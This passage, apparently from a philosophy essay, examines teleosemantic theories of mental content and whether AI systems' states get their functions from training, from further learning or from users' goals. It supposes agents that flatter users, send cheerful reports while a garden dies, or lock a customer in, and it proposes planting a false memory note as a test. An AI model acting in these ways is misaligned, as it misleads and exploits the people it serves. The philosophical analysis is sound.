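P(N comes to indicate F+ better | learning changes N, in E) ≈ 1.

When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she said "Look at the big kitty!" She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her past abilities don't show that her concept was about cats alone. Buckner holds that she was still thinking of cats, and made a mistake, because she would soon learn the difference. A frog that snaps at pellets, by contrast, would keep doing so however often they proved inedible. On this view, the frog's state has no forward-looking content, though it may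 have a simpler kind that comes from natural selection.

The theory still relies on history in one place, because the detectors for feathers and quacking get their simpler contents from evolution or conditioning. Buckner could probably do without those contents, since a signal can differ from a prediction even if neither is about anything, but it would be harder to remove the phrase "properly functioning" from the theory.

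### Ravens and the peephole

Ravens hide food and steal from one another's stores. When another raven is present, a raven hides its food faster and returns to its old hiding places less often, which suggests that it represents the other bird as seeing it. Sceptics reply that it may represent only the other bird's line of gaze, the straight line from the eyes to the nearest solid object. Buckner describes a similar dispute about chimpanzees that had lasted two decades, even though both sides agreed about everything the animals had done.

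In 2016, Buckner, Thomas Bugnyar and Stephan Reber published an experiment that tested whether ravens respond to being watched when they can't see another bird's gaze. The ravens first learned to watch through a peephole while an experimenter hid food, which they then stole. Later, each raven hid food beside a window with a cover, under three conditions. In the first, the cover was open and another raven was in view. In the second, the cover was closed and the raven could hear another bird behind it. In the third, the cover was closed but a peephole was open, and a loudspeaker played raven sounds with no bird present. With the peephole open, the ravens behaved as they did when they could see another raven watching, although they had no gaze to follow and had never hidden food near an open peephole before.

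Buckner suggests that the ravens had learned, as thieves, that a view through a peephole leads to the same opportunities as a view in the open. Their brains merged the two situations, so what they knew about being watched in the open also applied to peepholes. On his theory, the state had been about seeing all along, even when gaze was the only cue that could trigger it.

The experiment is good evidence that ravens can extend what they know to a very different cue, although some sceptics have not accepted even that. It is weaker evidence of what the state was about beforehand. A follower of Dretske could say that the state was about gaze until the raven learned about peepholes, and about something wider from then on. The results fit both this account and Buckner's. Buckner can reply that his account suggested the experiment, but to design it, the experimenters only needed to guess how the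 birds would generalise.

### When learning goes astray or never happens

Buckner doesn't require learning to finish. He cites William James, who described how practice taught him to tell claret from Burgundy. A drinker who keeps improving without ever becoming infallible can still have thoughts about claret, as long as the corrections keep pointing towards claret. If a prankster starts switching the labels at random, the corrections no longer point towards anything, so there is no F+. This seems right for a beginner who has only ever drunk from the prankster's bottles, but wrong for someone who has drunk claret for forty years and met the prankster last week. Those forty years would settle what she is thinking about, but the theory doesn't take them into account.

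A reviewer suggested to Buckner that learning could also lead his daughter's concept to be about tigers instead of cats. He agrees, but holds that her concept is about whatever learning is overwhelmingly likely to settle on. If there is a 97 per cent chance that it will settle on cats, she is thinking of cats today, even if she turns out to be among the 3 per cent whose concept changes its content later. If the concept is midway between the two, learning may split it into two concepts. Buckner welcomes such questions as matters for research.

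Because clusters can merge, it is less clear that the girl was wrong. If she only ever sees tigers through glass, she may have little need to predict them differently from cats. Her concept might then come to cover cat-like animals in general, and "big kitty" would have been correct. But suppose her parents have secretly taken jobs at a tiger reserve, where she will have to learn the difference. If the relevant environment is the one she will grow up in, the content of her thoughts changed when her parents took the jobs. If it is the one she lives in now, the theory needs an account of where that environment ends, and Bigelow and Pargetter had the same difficulty with natural habitats.

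Death is less of a problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barry Loewer objected to Dretske's 1986 proposal on the grounds that conditioning ends at death, so every creature eventually has a fixed list of cues it learned to use. Loewer wondered whether Dretske could appeal to cues the creature might have learned. Buckner's definition does something like this, because it concerns what learning would do if it changed the state. Just as a glass that never leaves its cupboard is still fragile, a child who died the day after visiting the zoo would still have been on course to distinguish cats from tigers.

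A person who survives but can no longer learn is a harder case. In 1953 a surgeon treating Henry Molaison's epilepsy removed a large part of his hippocampus on both sides. Molaison formed almost no new memories of facts or events in the remaining 55 years of his life, but he kept his vocabulary and could still hold a conversation. Buckner says that if an agent is constitutionally unable to improve, its states cannot be about more than it can distinguish at its best. Read strictly, this implies that some of Molaison's concepts lost part of their content during the operation. Buckner could answer that Molaison's learning was no longer functioning properly. But he would then need a theory of function to say what Molaison's hippocampus was for, just as he would for the ruined heart.

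### A few minutes of history

Swampman has no past, but he can learn from future errors. If he mistook a decoy for a duck, he would be surprised when it didn't quack, so on Buckner's theory his states can be about ducks as soon as he exists.

The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski makes a similar-sounding suggestion in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*. He holds that a thing means what something has optimised it to reflect. Swampman's thoughts might mean nothing at first. But as he looks around and considers his situation, his brain starts to make them fit the world better, and they gain meaning because the brain itself is now optimising them.

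Demski's suggestion is historical, as Demski classes it, but it relies on a shorter history. Swampman's thoughts gain meaning because his brain has already corrected them, not because it would correct them. If a second bolt of lightning killed him before he had noticed anything, he would never have had a meaningful thought on Demski's suggestion, whereas on Buckner's theory he might have had several. Demski also considers a version that needs no past optimiser, on which a thing has meaning if we can predict it well by supposing that it is optimised. This version implies that gas particles that happened to spell out "1+1=2" for an instant would mean something. Buckner's theory does not imply this, since a cloud of gas cannot correct itself.

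According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the philosopher Nicholas Shea also accepts that a new Swampman would not have settled content straight away, on the grounds that nothing yet makes its behaviour a success or a failure. Buckner has a good reply. If one Swampman's hand goes to a cup and another's always goes slightly to the right of it, only the second would change his aim after a few tries. That difference exists before either has moved, when neither has succeeded at anything.

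### When the weights stop changing

During pre-training, a language model learns in much the way Buckner has in mind. The text itself supplies the corrections, so nobody has to label the answers. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares this process to natural selection, but on Buckner's theory what matters is how further training would change the model.

Learning from future errors would make the model better at predicting text. Suppose a newspaper wrongly reports that it rained in Lisbon on a dry day. A model predicting the text of that report is correct if it predicts "rain" and wrong if it predicts "sunshine". Most reports are accurate, so a model that learns what people write about rain usually learns about rain too. Where the two differ, correction moves the model towards what people write.

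A model's weights ordinarily stay fixed after training. An AI agent, a model that can use software and act over many steps, might look after a garden. It reads an electronic rain gauge and cancels the watering whenever an internal state R occurs. Every morning at six, a neighbour's sprinkler wets the gauge, R occurs and the plants go unwatered. If the agent consults only the gauge and starts each day with the same weights and no record of the day before, it will repeat the mistake for as long as it runs. On Buckner's theory, the agent is in the same position as the frog, and R is only about the gauge being wet.

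The agent might do better within a single session if it could also check the weather radar. Models can often find their own mistakes. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that a model trained mainly with rewards for correct final answers had begun to re-examine its earlier steps. Later that year, in *Self-Correction Bench*, Ken Tsui found that models often corrected an error in a user's message but missed the same error in their own answer. Adding the word "Wait" closed most of the gap, which suggests that the models already had the ability but weren't using it.

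Some of this checking seems to involve a comparison inside the network. In another 2025 experiment, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted an out-of-place word into a reply by the company's model Claude and asked Claude whether it had meant to say the word. Claude typically called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added the activation pattern for that word to an earlier stage of processing, Claude was more likely to accept the word as intended. The model's answer depended partly on whether the word matched its earlier activations, which is at least similar to checking a prediction against an input.

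Buckner requires an agent to detect an error and also to be disposed to change the representation so that the error becomes less likely in future. Withdrawing one answer doesn't show this disposition. But suppose the gardener mentions the sprinkler, and for the rest of the session the agent disregards wet readings at six unless the radar shows rain. R now occurs in response to different readings and tracks rain better, although the agent's weights haven't changed. It is reasonable to count this as the kind of learning Buckner requires, but it disappears when the session ends.

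The agent could make its learning last by saving a note about the sprinkler and reading it every morning, much as Molaison might have used a notebook. Buckner ascribes content to whole agents, so his theory gives no obvious reason to ignore learning outside the weights. So two copies of the same model, one with a memory file and one without, could process the same gauge reading and differ in what R is about.

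But the notes would have to improve the agent's performance systematically. In a network that learns from prediction errors, a bad revision tends to cause more errors, which lead to further revisions. A false note, by contrast, might stay in the file for months while the agent explained away everything that conflicted with it. Researchers could test this by planting a false note about the gauge and seeing whether the agent removed it.

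Further training would change the weights themselves, and the definition concerns only what learning would do if it took place. But developers could train the same model in different ways. R might come to track rain if they used records from weather stations, or whatever pleases the gardener if they used her ratings. Until somebody chooses, neither outcome has to be overwhelmingly likely, and a choice that depends on the developers' intentions cannot explain original intentionality. Buckner also excludes learning in which an outside teacher supplies the right answers, because the theory would then rely on the teacher for what it is supposed to explain.

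Some experimental models keep learning from their own prediction errors while in use. In December 2025, Arnuv Tandon and colleagues described a language model that updates some of its weights by predicting each next word as it reads a long document. This model is much closer to what Buckner describes than one with fixed weights is, but its errors still concern text. If a similar system learned from gauge and radar readings, its errors would concern instruments that respond to the weather, and its corrections would be more likely to make its states track rain.

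## Can an AI system's training history give its states functions?

On Buckner's theory, content depends on how further learning would correct a system, but most philosophers who apply teleosemantics to AI appeal to the corrections that training has already made. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) calls this historical approach influential, although it argues for an alternative. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusted a language model's weights because of what the network did with them, so the model has a history even though it has no ancestors that survived or died out.

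### Training as selection

A simplified network shows how this could work. Suppose that an activation, R, happens to be slightly higher than usual when a passage describes rain. The weights start out random, so this is an accident. Suppose also that R feeds directly into the network's score for the word "umbrella", through a connection with weight w. The network processes the words "It was pouring, so she took an" and gives "umbrella", which is in fact the next word, a probability p of 0.2. With the usual measure of error, −log p, the algorithm changes the weight by

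Δw = η(1 − p)R,

where η is a small number that sets the size of each step. If η is 0.1 and R is 1, then w rises by 0.08. If R had been 0, w would have stayed the same. When some other word comes next, the change is −ηpR, so w falls if R was active. Over many passages, the connection becomes strong because R tended to be active where people wrote "umbrella", and those passages were mostly about rain. The algorithm sends similar corrections back to the weights that produce R, which make it respond more reliably to whatever was helping.

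R now promotes the word partly because R carried information about rain. Dretske called this process recruitment, and an etiological theorist can conclude that R has acquired the function of carrying that information. If a passage about a burst pipe later activates R, R has failed to perform its function, and the network has misrepresented the weather.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes the same process in AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The network develops a pattern of activity that occurs with pictures of pandas, and training tends to preserve the weights that lead from that pattern to the label "panda". In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein extend the idea to language models. Like traits that increase fitness, weight settings that reduce prediction error are more likely to last.

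Something can persist because of its effects without having a function. Butlin repeats a counterexample from Boorse, in which a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but nobody thinks poisoning people is the leak's function. Butlin follows Shea in counting learning from feedback as a source of functions alongside natural selection, on the grounds that both build complex systems that reliably produce certain results. The approach also allows for by-products. Weights that hardly affect the error stay near their random starting values, and any information they help to carry plays no part in keeping them there.

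### Directed changes and a single network

Mutations occur whether or not they will be useful, whereas the training algorithm calculates which way to move each weight. Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference is irrelevant, because both processes optimise something and so provide a standard of normal performance. On an etiological theory, a thing's past effects must also explain why it is there. When the algorithm first gives w a new value, that value has no past effects. But the size of the change depends on what R was doing when "umbrella" came up, and if the change makes later predictions worse, later steps will tend to reverse it. So past performance does explain why the connection is as strong as it is.

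Natural selection also works on many organisms, while engineers usually train one network. Butlin answers that feedback preserves or modifies the features of a single system much as selection makes traits more or less common in a population. Garson's stricter version of the etiological theory requires some members of a population to outlast or outbreed others, as some connections between brain cells outlast others during development. A network's weights fit this description poorly, because the training algorithm adjusts all of them and eliminates none. However, much human learning probably works by strengthening and weakening connections within one brain. Reading is too recent for natural selection to have shaped any part of the brain for it, so if such learning conferred no functions, nothing in a reader's brain would have the function of recognising the letter A.

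Engineers choose the measure of error, but these functions need not depend on human purposes, as a trackpad's function does. Greyhounds run fast because breeders wanted fast dogs, but on the etiological theory, the function of their leg muscles depends on which dogs left puppies and why. The breeders' wishes helped cause that history, but the muscles would have the same function if natural selection had favored fast dogs instead. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, make a related point about the text that models learn from. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and can think about it only because of what others have said or written, yet their thoughts are about uranium without anyone having to interpret them. A model's states could likewise owe their content to people without needing people to interpret them.

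Wu (2026) raises a more general doubt in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, arguing that teleosemantics, like its main competitors, can explain what a state represents only if the system is already organised to use states as representations. The formula for Δw doesn't require such organisation, since R begins as a number with a lucky correlation. But Wu also distinguishes a state that compresses statistical patterns from one whose use by the system is sensitive to what the state is about, and it isn't obvious which R has become. R was active both in passages about rain and in passages containing words like "pouring", "soaked" and "clouds", and either fact could explain why it helped to predict "umbrella".

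### Word statistics or the world

Accounts that appeal to training must therefore specify which information a state has the function of carrying. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) gives a fourth answer, based on how the arrangement of a network's activations matches the arrangement of other things.

| Account | What confers the function | What the states can be about |
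|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and Levinstein | Any training that reduces error, including plain text prediction | Features of the world that help to predict text |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Fine-tuning on people's preferences and, in limited domains, pre-training | Features of the world that make answers accurate or text predictable |
| Butlin | Any learning from feedback | Left open, since the paper is about agency |
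| Williams | Whichever training stabilised the model's behaviour and so set its task | Whatever the activations have to match for the model to succeed at that task |

In pre-training, a language model is scored only on how high a probability it gives the next word. For this reason, Butlin doubted in 2021 that a model's outputs could be meaningful, though Butlin has since modified this view. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) supports the original doubt with a thought experiment in which engineers train a model on a sophisticated artificial language whose words refer to nothing. The model would presumably learn to predict that language very well.

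This shows that the training procedure does not guarantee states about the world, but it might still produce them when the training text is about the world. Similarly, natural selection would not have produced eyes in a lineage that had always lived in a dark cave, but that is no reason to doubt that eyes elsewhere are for seeing.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) argues that current language models have serious trouble meeting teleosemantics' condition about selection history. It concludes that a pre-trained model's activations represent co-occurrence statistics, which record how often words appear near one another, and that fine-tuning then redirects the activations towards human beliefs expressed in the training text and in people's annotations of the model's output. The paper also argues that a system can at least understand things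 without having states that are about the world, so it does not infer that models are incompetent.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply to this sort of objection that tracking the world may be a means of predicting text. For example, some grasp of physics helps in continuing a physics textbook. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that there are vastly more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network with limited capacity will do better by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. On their view, predicting the next word is only a model's "proximate" function, and its states may also have "ultimate" functions that concern the world. But they think that pre-training alone confers such functions only in limited domains, such as a board game with strict rules.

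A comparison with evolution supports the reply. Natural selection favours whatever leads to more descendants, but the frog's inner state is about flies or food, not descendants. Similarly, pre-training rewards only the prediction of words, but that doesn't show that a model's states are only about words.

There is still an important difference between the two cases. A frog that swallows a pellet gets no nourishment, but a model that correctly predicted the false newspaper report of rain in Lisbon would have made no error. Once we know what a writer believed, the facts make no further difference to which word the writer put next:

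P(next word | belief, fact) = P(next word | belief).

This suggests that even a pre-trained model's states would be about what writers believe. The ICML paper attributes that content only to fine-tuned models.

However, the equation concerns one passage, and training uses a great many. Thousands of people who have never met write that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and they agree because it is. A state that tracks this fact helps predict what they all write. If people share a mistake because they copied it from one another, a state that tracks the mistake will help instead. A historical theorist could therefore say that content varies with the topic, so some of a model's states are about the world and others are about a common opinion.

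Williams suggests a way to test this. A street map represents a city partly because the arrangement of its lines matches the arrangement of the streets. In some language models, the step from the activations for "France" to those for "Paris" seems to resemble the step from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that adding one pattern of numbers to a model's activations pushed its answer from a country towards that country's capital. The same pattern worked for many countries, although it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. But such an arrangement may match both the real pairs of countries and capitals and the statistics of which words occur together. Williams holds that the match that explains the model's success determines the content, and that its training determines what counts as success.

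Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it for a few weeks. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has succeeded if its task is to produce probable words, but failed if its task is to answer correctly. Williams thinks that a model that has only been pre-trained has the task of producing probable words, while fine-tuning on people's ratings can give a model the task of answering correctly.

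A pre-trained model might still use real geography to work out which words are probable. When continuing a text by someone bad at geography, it might start from the true capital and then adjust its answer to include a likely mistake. To test this, researchers need countries for which the facts and the word statistics differ, such as Australia, whose name probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". Williams proposes changing a model's activations to match the real capitals more closely, then changing them to match the word statistics more closely, and seeing which change improves its predictions more.

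Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023. They altered two models' activations for city names to match the cities' real coordinates less closely, and the models became much worse at naming each city's country. As Williams points out, Chen and colleagues did not try the corresponding change for word statistics. They also scored the answers by whether they were true, although both models had learned only to predict text. The experiment is good evidence that the models used something that matches geography, but it can't show whether it was useful because of that match.

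### Learning from ratings and rewards

Coelho Mollo and Millière put more weight on fine-tuning. In their example, judges choose the answer in each pair that contains more truth and less falsehood, and an algorithm makes the chosen answers more probable. Activations that carry information about Polish geography help the model give the answers that judges choose, so these activations acquire the function of carrying it. The model may still make many mistakes, since a state can have a function without performing it reliably.

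But judges can reward only what they believe to be true. If they all thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, fine-tuning would favour "Sydney". Cojocariu (2026) argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that the selection history of language models gets its connection with the world from human raters. Cojocariu also points out that teleosemantics became credible as an account of creatures that had no language and had to feed and flee, whereas training selects models for producing adequate language.

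The point about Warsaw applies to judges as well as writers. If judges check reliable sources, the truth explains which answers they agree on. But if they tend to prefer flattery, training will favour states that track what pleases people, and those states will have quite different content.

Some training rewards do not depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. If a model is rewarded for writing programs that pass a set of tests, a program that crashes gets no reward, even if every engineer would have approved it. An activation that tracks whether a certain file exists could be useful in this training because of the file itself. This is probably the best case for historical theories, although the resulting contents would mostly concern files and programs.

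Butlin thinks that the kind of training also determines whether a system has goals. The labels AlexNet produced had no effect on which photograph came next, and in pre-training a language model's prediction does not change the rest of the passage. In reinforcement learning, a system's outputs affect its later inputs, and the algorithm gives an action credit for rewards that arrive several steps later. So a game-playing program can learn to make a move that scores nothing now but leads to a high score later. Butlin holds that a system needs this sort of history to have goals, but that learning from any kind of feedback can give its parts functions. A heart, for example, has a function but doesn't pursue anything. A pre-trained model could therefore have states with functions without being an agent.

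Grindrod finds it odd that fine-tuning, a fairly marginal part of training, should determine whether a model has intentionality. Pre-training produces most of what makes these models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness is irrelevant, because quite simple animals have states with content and a complex system might have none. That is a good answer, and reinforcement learning has become a much larger part of training since Grindrod wrote. But a state can gain a function from fine-tuning only if fine-tuning helped to shape or preserve it. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that their argument applies only to subjects on which fine-tuning emphasised accuracy. If no judge ever saw an answer about Poland, a model's states might have content about French geography but none about Polish geography, even if it answered questions about both equally well.

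### Meaning through a shared language

Grindrod thinks a model's words can be meaningful even if nothing inside the model is about anything. People use words meaningfully by taking part in a language that already exists, and perhaps models do the same.

Grindrod develops this idea with two theories. The British philosopher Gareth Evans divided the users of a name into producers, who deal directly with the thing it names, and consumers, who rely on information that producers have passed on. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle" and can still use it to refer to Aristotle. Grindrod suggests that a language model is a consumer of every name it uses.

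The other theory is Millikan's account of language, which holds that words and sentence forms have functions because speakers keep reproducing them for what they do. Declarative sentences, for example, have the function of producing beliefs in hearers. A language model's training makes it sensitive to why people have used a word in the past, so its own uses of the word belong to the same lineage. By contrast, if an ant crawling over sand happened to trace the word "rain", the word's history would not explain the marks. Grindrod also excludes a very simple program that picks each word from the previous word alone, because it captures too little about why people use words as they do. It is unclear where, between such a program and a language model, a program would begin to use words meaningfully.

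Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in the practice of using a name, and Grindrod drops this requirement. Without it, something else has to determine whether "bank" in a model's output refers to a riverbank or a place that keeps money. Grindrod mentions a proposal that the rest of the conversation can determine this. But even if this account succeeds, it applies to the model's words and doesn't establish whether its activations are about anything. The words would have meaning only because people had already created a meaningful language, so they would lack the original intentionality that teleosemanticists want to explain.

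### A network made by chance

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a counterpart of Swampman. An engineer sets up an untrained network with random weights, and by coincidence every weight matches the corresponding weight in a fully trained model. For a model with ten billion 16-bit weights, the chance of this would be one in 2 to the power of 160 billion, if each bit were equally likely to be 0 or 1. The two networks would perform the same calculations on any input.

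On a historical theory, the trained network's states have functions but the chance-made network's states do not. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this. They say that the chance-made network initially has no causal connection with the world, and that nothing in its past makes some of its outputs successes and others failures. The causal connection would begin as soon as somebody typed a sentence about the rain outside, so their verdict depends on the lack of a history of selection. They add that even brief fine-tuning would start to supply one. Grindrod's account seems to have a similar result, because the past uses of "rain" do not explain why this network prints the word. A historical theorist can still attribute functions to the many copies of a trained model that companies run, by saying that copying passes on functions much as inheritance does.

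Forward-looking and counterfactual theories need something other than survival or fitness for an AI system's states to contribute to. If there is such a thing, the propensity theory gives both networks the same functions, because identical weights have identical dispositions in the same surroundings. This would not hold if a system's natural habitat depends on its past, as Garson suspects, because the chance-made network would then have no habitat. On Nanay's theory, a state's function depends on whether it would help by carrying information about rain, and this would be the same for two networks in the same data centre. On Buckner's theory, the same further training would correct both networks in the same way, so either their states have the same content or neither network's states have any.

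No experiment on the networks' workings could tell them apart. Altering R would change the output of both in the same way, and both would give the same answer to a user who asked for the capital of Poland. The case for ignoring history is therefore at least as strong as it was for Davidson and Swampman in their separate laboratories. A historical theorist can point out that training explains why one network's states are so useful, while the other's are useful by sheer luck. That is a real difference in how the networks came to work, but it isn't needed to explain what they will do next.

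Since no such network will ever exist, a defender of the historical theory might follow Papineau and not worry about it. But Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider a milder coincidence, in which pre-training alone produces the same weights that another model reached through fine-tuning. They conclude that states which get their content from fine-tuning in one model would lack that content in the other. A very similar case can arise without any coincidence.

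In one common form of reinforcement learning, a model gives several answers to the same question, and the algorithm reinforces each according to

A = r − r̄,

where r is the answer's score and r̄ is the average score. If three answers out of four are right and the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0, then A is +0.25 for each right answer and −0.75 for the wrong one. If all four are right, A is 0 for every answer, and in the simplest version of the method the weights do not change. Suppose that a pre-trained model already answers every question about capitals correctly, and its developers put it through this training. It finishes with exactly the weights it had at the start.

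Suppose that, on Williams's account, the training gave the model the task of answering correctly. Then if Poland moved its capital to Kraków, "Warsaw" would be a mistake when this model said it but a success when a copy that never had the training did. The model would have this task only because the training would have corrected it if it had been wrong, which is a counterfactual rather than a fact about what actually shaped the weights. Suppose instead that the training didn't give the model this task. Then a model can acquire the task only by making mistakes during training, and one that was right from the beginning still has only the task of producing probable words.

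## What would the parts of an AI system have to contribute to?

Anyone who asks those two copies for the capital of Poland wants the same thing from both. So perhaps a forward-looking or counterfactual theory could replace survival and fitness with what users want. Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the historical approach to language models, but even they allow that the best theory of content for artificial networks may differ substantially from the one for living things.

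In the gardening agent, state R responds to a wet rain gauge and cancels the watering. R might help the gardener get what she wants. It might help the agent stay in use, or keep its own machinery running. Or it might help the agent reach goals of its own, if it has any.

### The goals of users

Philosophers disagree about what gives an artifact its function. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists the designers' intentions, the users' practices and goals, the artifact's role in a larger system (such as a spam filter's role in an email service), and its history of selection and use. Nanay (2013), in *Artifact Categorization and the Modal Theory of Artifact Function*, rejects the view that the designers' intentions determine function, which is probably most people's first answer, because of cases like the slinky. The inventor of this coiled spring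 apparently designed it for an instrument that measured the horsepower of battleships, but its function now is to "walk" downstairs.

Nanay therefore applies his modal theory to artifacts, with the user's goals in place of fitness. An artifact has the function of doing F if its doing F would help to fulfil its user's goals. As before, he compares nearby worlds to decide what would help. A slinky in a drawer keeps its function because it would serve someone's goals if they took it out. Likewise, a part has the function of doing F if its doing F would contribute to the goals of the person using the whole. R's function is to carry information about rain, because doing so would help the gardener. It has this function even on mornings when the sprinkler has wet the gauge.

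People can use almost anything in thousands of ways, and Nanay wants to avoid giving every object thousands of functions. Suppose he props a door open with his laptop on the day he moves into a flat. He denies that this makes propping doors a function of the laptop, because it's easy to find a nearby world in which the laptop holds the door and this does nothing for him. If he liked the arrangement and kept it, the laptop would serve his goals in a wider range of nearby worlds, and propping the door could become one of its functions. The distinction is sensible, but it doesn't follow from his definition, because propping the door with the laptop is still useful in the very nearest worlds. The definition couldn't exclude the inflamed appendix for the same reason.

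*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* also starts from people's purposes, but does not use possible worlds. It defines a system's deployment function as whatever people design, deploy or use the system to do. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training rewarded it only for predicting words. A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's function by doing F. Any use counts, so the laptop does have the function of holding a door open when someone uses it as a doorstop on moving day, and a chatbot that a swindler uses to write fraudulent emails has the function of writing them. If the designers also built the chatbot to refuse such requests, the activations that trigger a refusal serve one of its functions and hinder another.

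As the paper reports, Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque neural networks have no functions derived from intentions. Training produces these components, and the engineers usually have no beliefs about how the components work, so they can hardly intend them to do anything specific. The paper responds with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater. In 2017 Marie Jackson and colleagues studied the minerals responsible, which form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know these structures existed, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. The paper concludes that forming the plates was the minerals' function, because that is how they contributed to what the Romans wanted.

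Hurshman could accept everything in this story except the word "function", and say that the minerals merely play a causal role in something that people intended. The issue is whether a component can fail at its job. The paper sets three requirements for an account of functions in AI: components must be able to malfunction, their states must be able to misrepresent, and the functions must be relevant to what researchers are trying to explain. It holds that etiological functions meet the first two and deployment functions meet all three.

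The system's purpose certainly supplies a standard for the system, but it is less clear that it supplies one for each component. The definition seems to take the function away from any component that doesn't do F, as Cummins's theory did. The paper avoids this by considering a component's "characteristic" contribution, presumably what it contributes on most occasions or in most copies. R would then keep its function, since it is right on most mornings, but a component that had never worked in any copy would have none. Nanay's "would contribute" could cover that component, but it covers too much else. The gardener would also benefit if R carried information about tomorrow's share prices, so that would count as a function of R too.

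To misrepresent, R must also occur on a dry day and guide the agent. If R stopped occurring, it would fail to carry information about rain and so fail to help the gardener, but a state that never occurs doesn't represent anything falsely.

The third requirement is the paper's main reason for preferring deployment functions. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, attribute contents to activations because they want to predict failures, correct bad behaviour and build more useful models. The paper argues that these researchers care about how a component contributes to the tasks people now give the model, and that this may differ from the role it acquired in training.

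This is a good argument against putting history first, but it doesn't obviously favour deployment functions. Suppose a hospital deploys a chatbot to help with diagnosis, and one of the chatbot's states mostly tracks what the patient would like to hear. On the deployment account, the state may have the function of tracking the disease and be doing it badly. A researcher who wants to predict the chatbot's mistakes will do better by describing the state as a fairly accurate record of the patient's hopes. Training may explain why the state tracks those hopes, but she only needs to know what it tracks now to make the prediction. She can use the hospital's purpose to decide which predictions are worth making.

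### Whether such content is only derived

A user's goal already has content, so deployment functions cannot explain original intentionality, any more than the trackpad's function could. Bigelow and Pargetter similarly warned that tracing functions to plans may be circular, because a plan represents the result it aims at, and representations may themselves presuppose functions. But there is no circle if the gardener's wants get their content from somewhere else, perhaps from evolution and learning. R's content would then depend on the content of her wants, but not vice versa.

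R would still differ from the note about rain on the kitchen table. The note means something only if somebody understands it, but R could mean something even if nobody knew it existed. The gardener's goals determine what counts as success, and facts about the network determine which states contribute to success and how. She and the engineers could all be mistaken about R, and an experiment could correct them, whereas a family could hardly be wrong in the same way about what it means by its own notes.

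*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* takes a similar view of what a language model writes, but bases it on what the designers intended. A thermostat has no intentions, but when it displays the correct temperature it displays a truth, because its makers designed it to do so. Designers likewise meant language models to give true answers to questions, and succeeded, so the answers can be true or false. The paper adds that a duplicate of a language model made by accident would not be stating truths. On the deployment account, the duplicate could state truths as soon as it had a customer.

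Coelho Mollo and Millière go further and argue that training can give language models intrinsic meaning, which doesn't depend on how anyone uses or interprets them. The issue is far from settled, and one of the main research questions of a Danish programme, *Functions and Representations in AI Systems*, is what role users' and designers' intentions play in shaping components' functions.

### Being kept, copied and redeployed

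A company keeps a model running while customers pay for it, copies the weights onto more machines as demand grows, and withdraws the model when something better or cheaper comes along. This looks a little like survival and reproduction. Bigelow and Pargetter's suggestion that functions are propensities to be selected could cover it, and we can leave out what people have in mind when they do the selecting. R would then have the function of carrying information about rain if

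P(K | R carries information about rain) > P(K | R does not carry it),

where K is the agent's still being in use a year from now, and the two agents are otherwise alike. If the gardener would renew her subscription with a probability of 0.80 when R works and 0.60 when it doesn't, R passes.

This proposal is attractive because R's content might not be derived. A flower's colour has the function of attracting bees, and the flower depends on the bees' choices for its descendants, but nobody infers that the colour has this function only because bees intend it to. The gardener's decision to renew could play the same role as the bees' visits. She has reasons for renewing, but the definition includes only the fact that she renews.

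Which functions an AI system's parts have depends on what we count as the system's survival. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic undertook to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. If a model survives whenever its weights do, then the parts of Anthropic's models have hardly any functions, because nothing inside the models makes much difference to their survival. Counting the survival of individual running copies instead doesn't help, since companies start and stop them all day for reasons unrelated to how well they work. The proposal is most plausible if K concerns whether people keep using the model.

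But people keep using a product for many reasons. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT, then restored it to paying customers within days after many users protested. Some of them missed its warmth more than its accuracy. Suppose the gardener never looks at her plants and relies on the agent's cheerful weekly reports. She would renew with a probability of 0.80 whether or not R worked, even if the garden died. R would then have no function, but the states that kept the reports cheerful would.

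A fault could also have a function. If some quirk of the agent made it very difficult to move a customer's records to a competitor, the quirk would raise the chance of renewal, so it would have the function of trapping her. This case resembles Boorse's leaking gas hose. One could fairly reply that biology has unpleasant cases too, since parasites have parts that are for preventing their hosts from getting rid of them. The gardener's case is harder to answer, because R would stop being about rain because a customer had stopped checking her plants, and her checking seems to have little to do with R's content.

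### Keeping itself going

Animals also maintain themselves from moment to moment, and some philosophers base functions on this alone. Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno set out the best-known version in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (2009). On their account, a trait has a function in a system when:

1. the trait contributes to maintaining the system's organisation;
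2. that organisation in turn helps to produce and maintain the trait;
3. the system is differentiated, meaning that it produces distinct structures that contribute in different ways.

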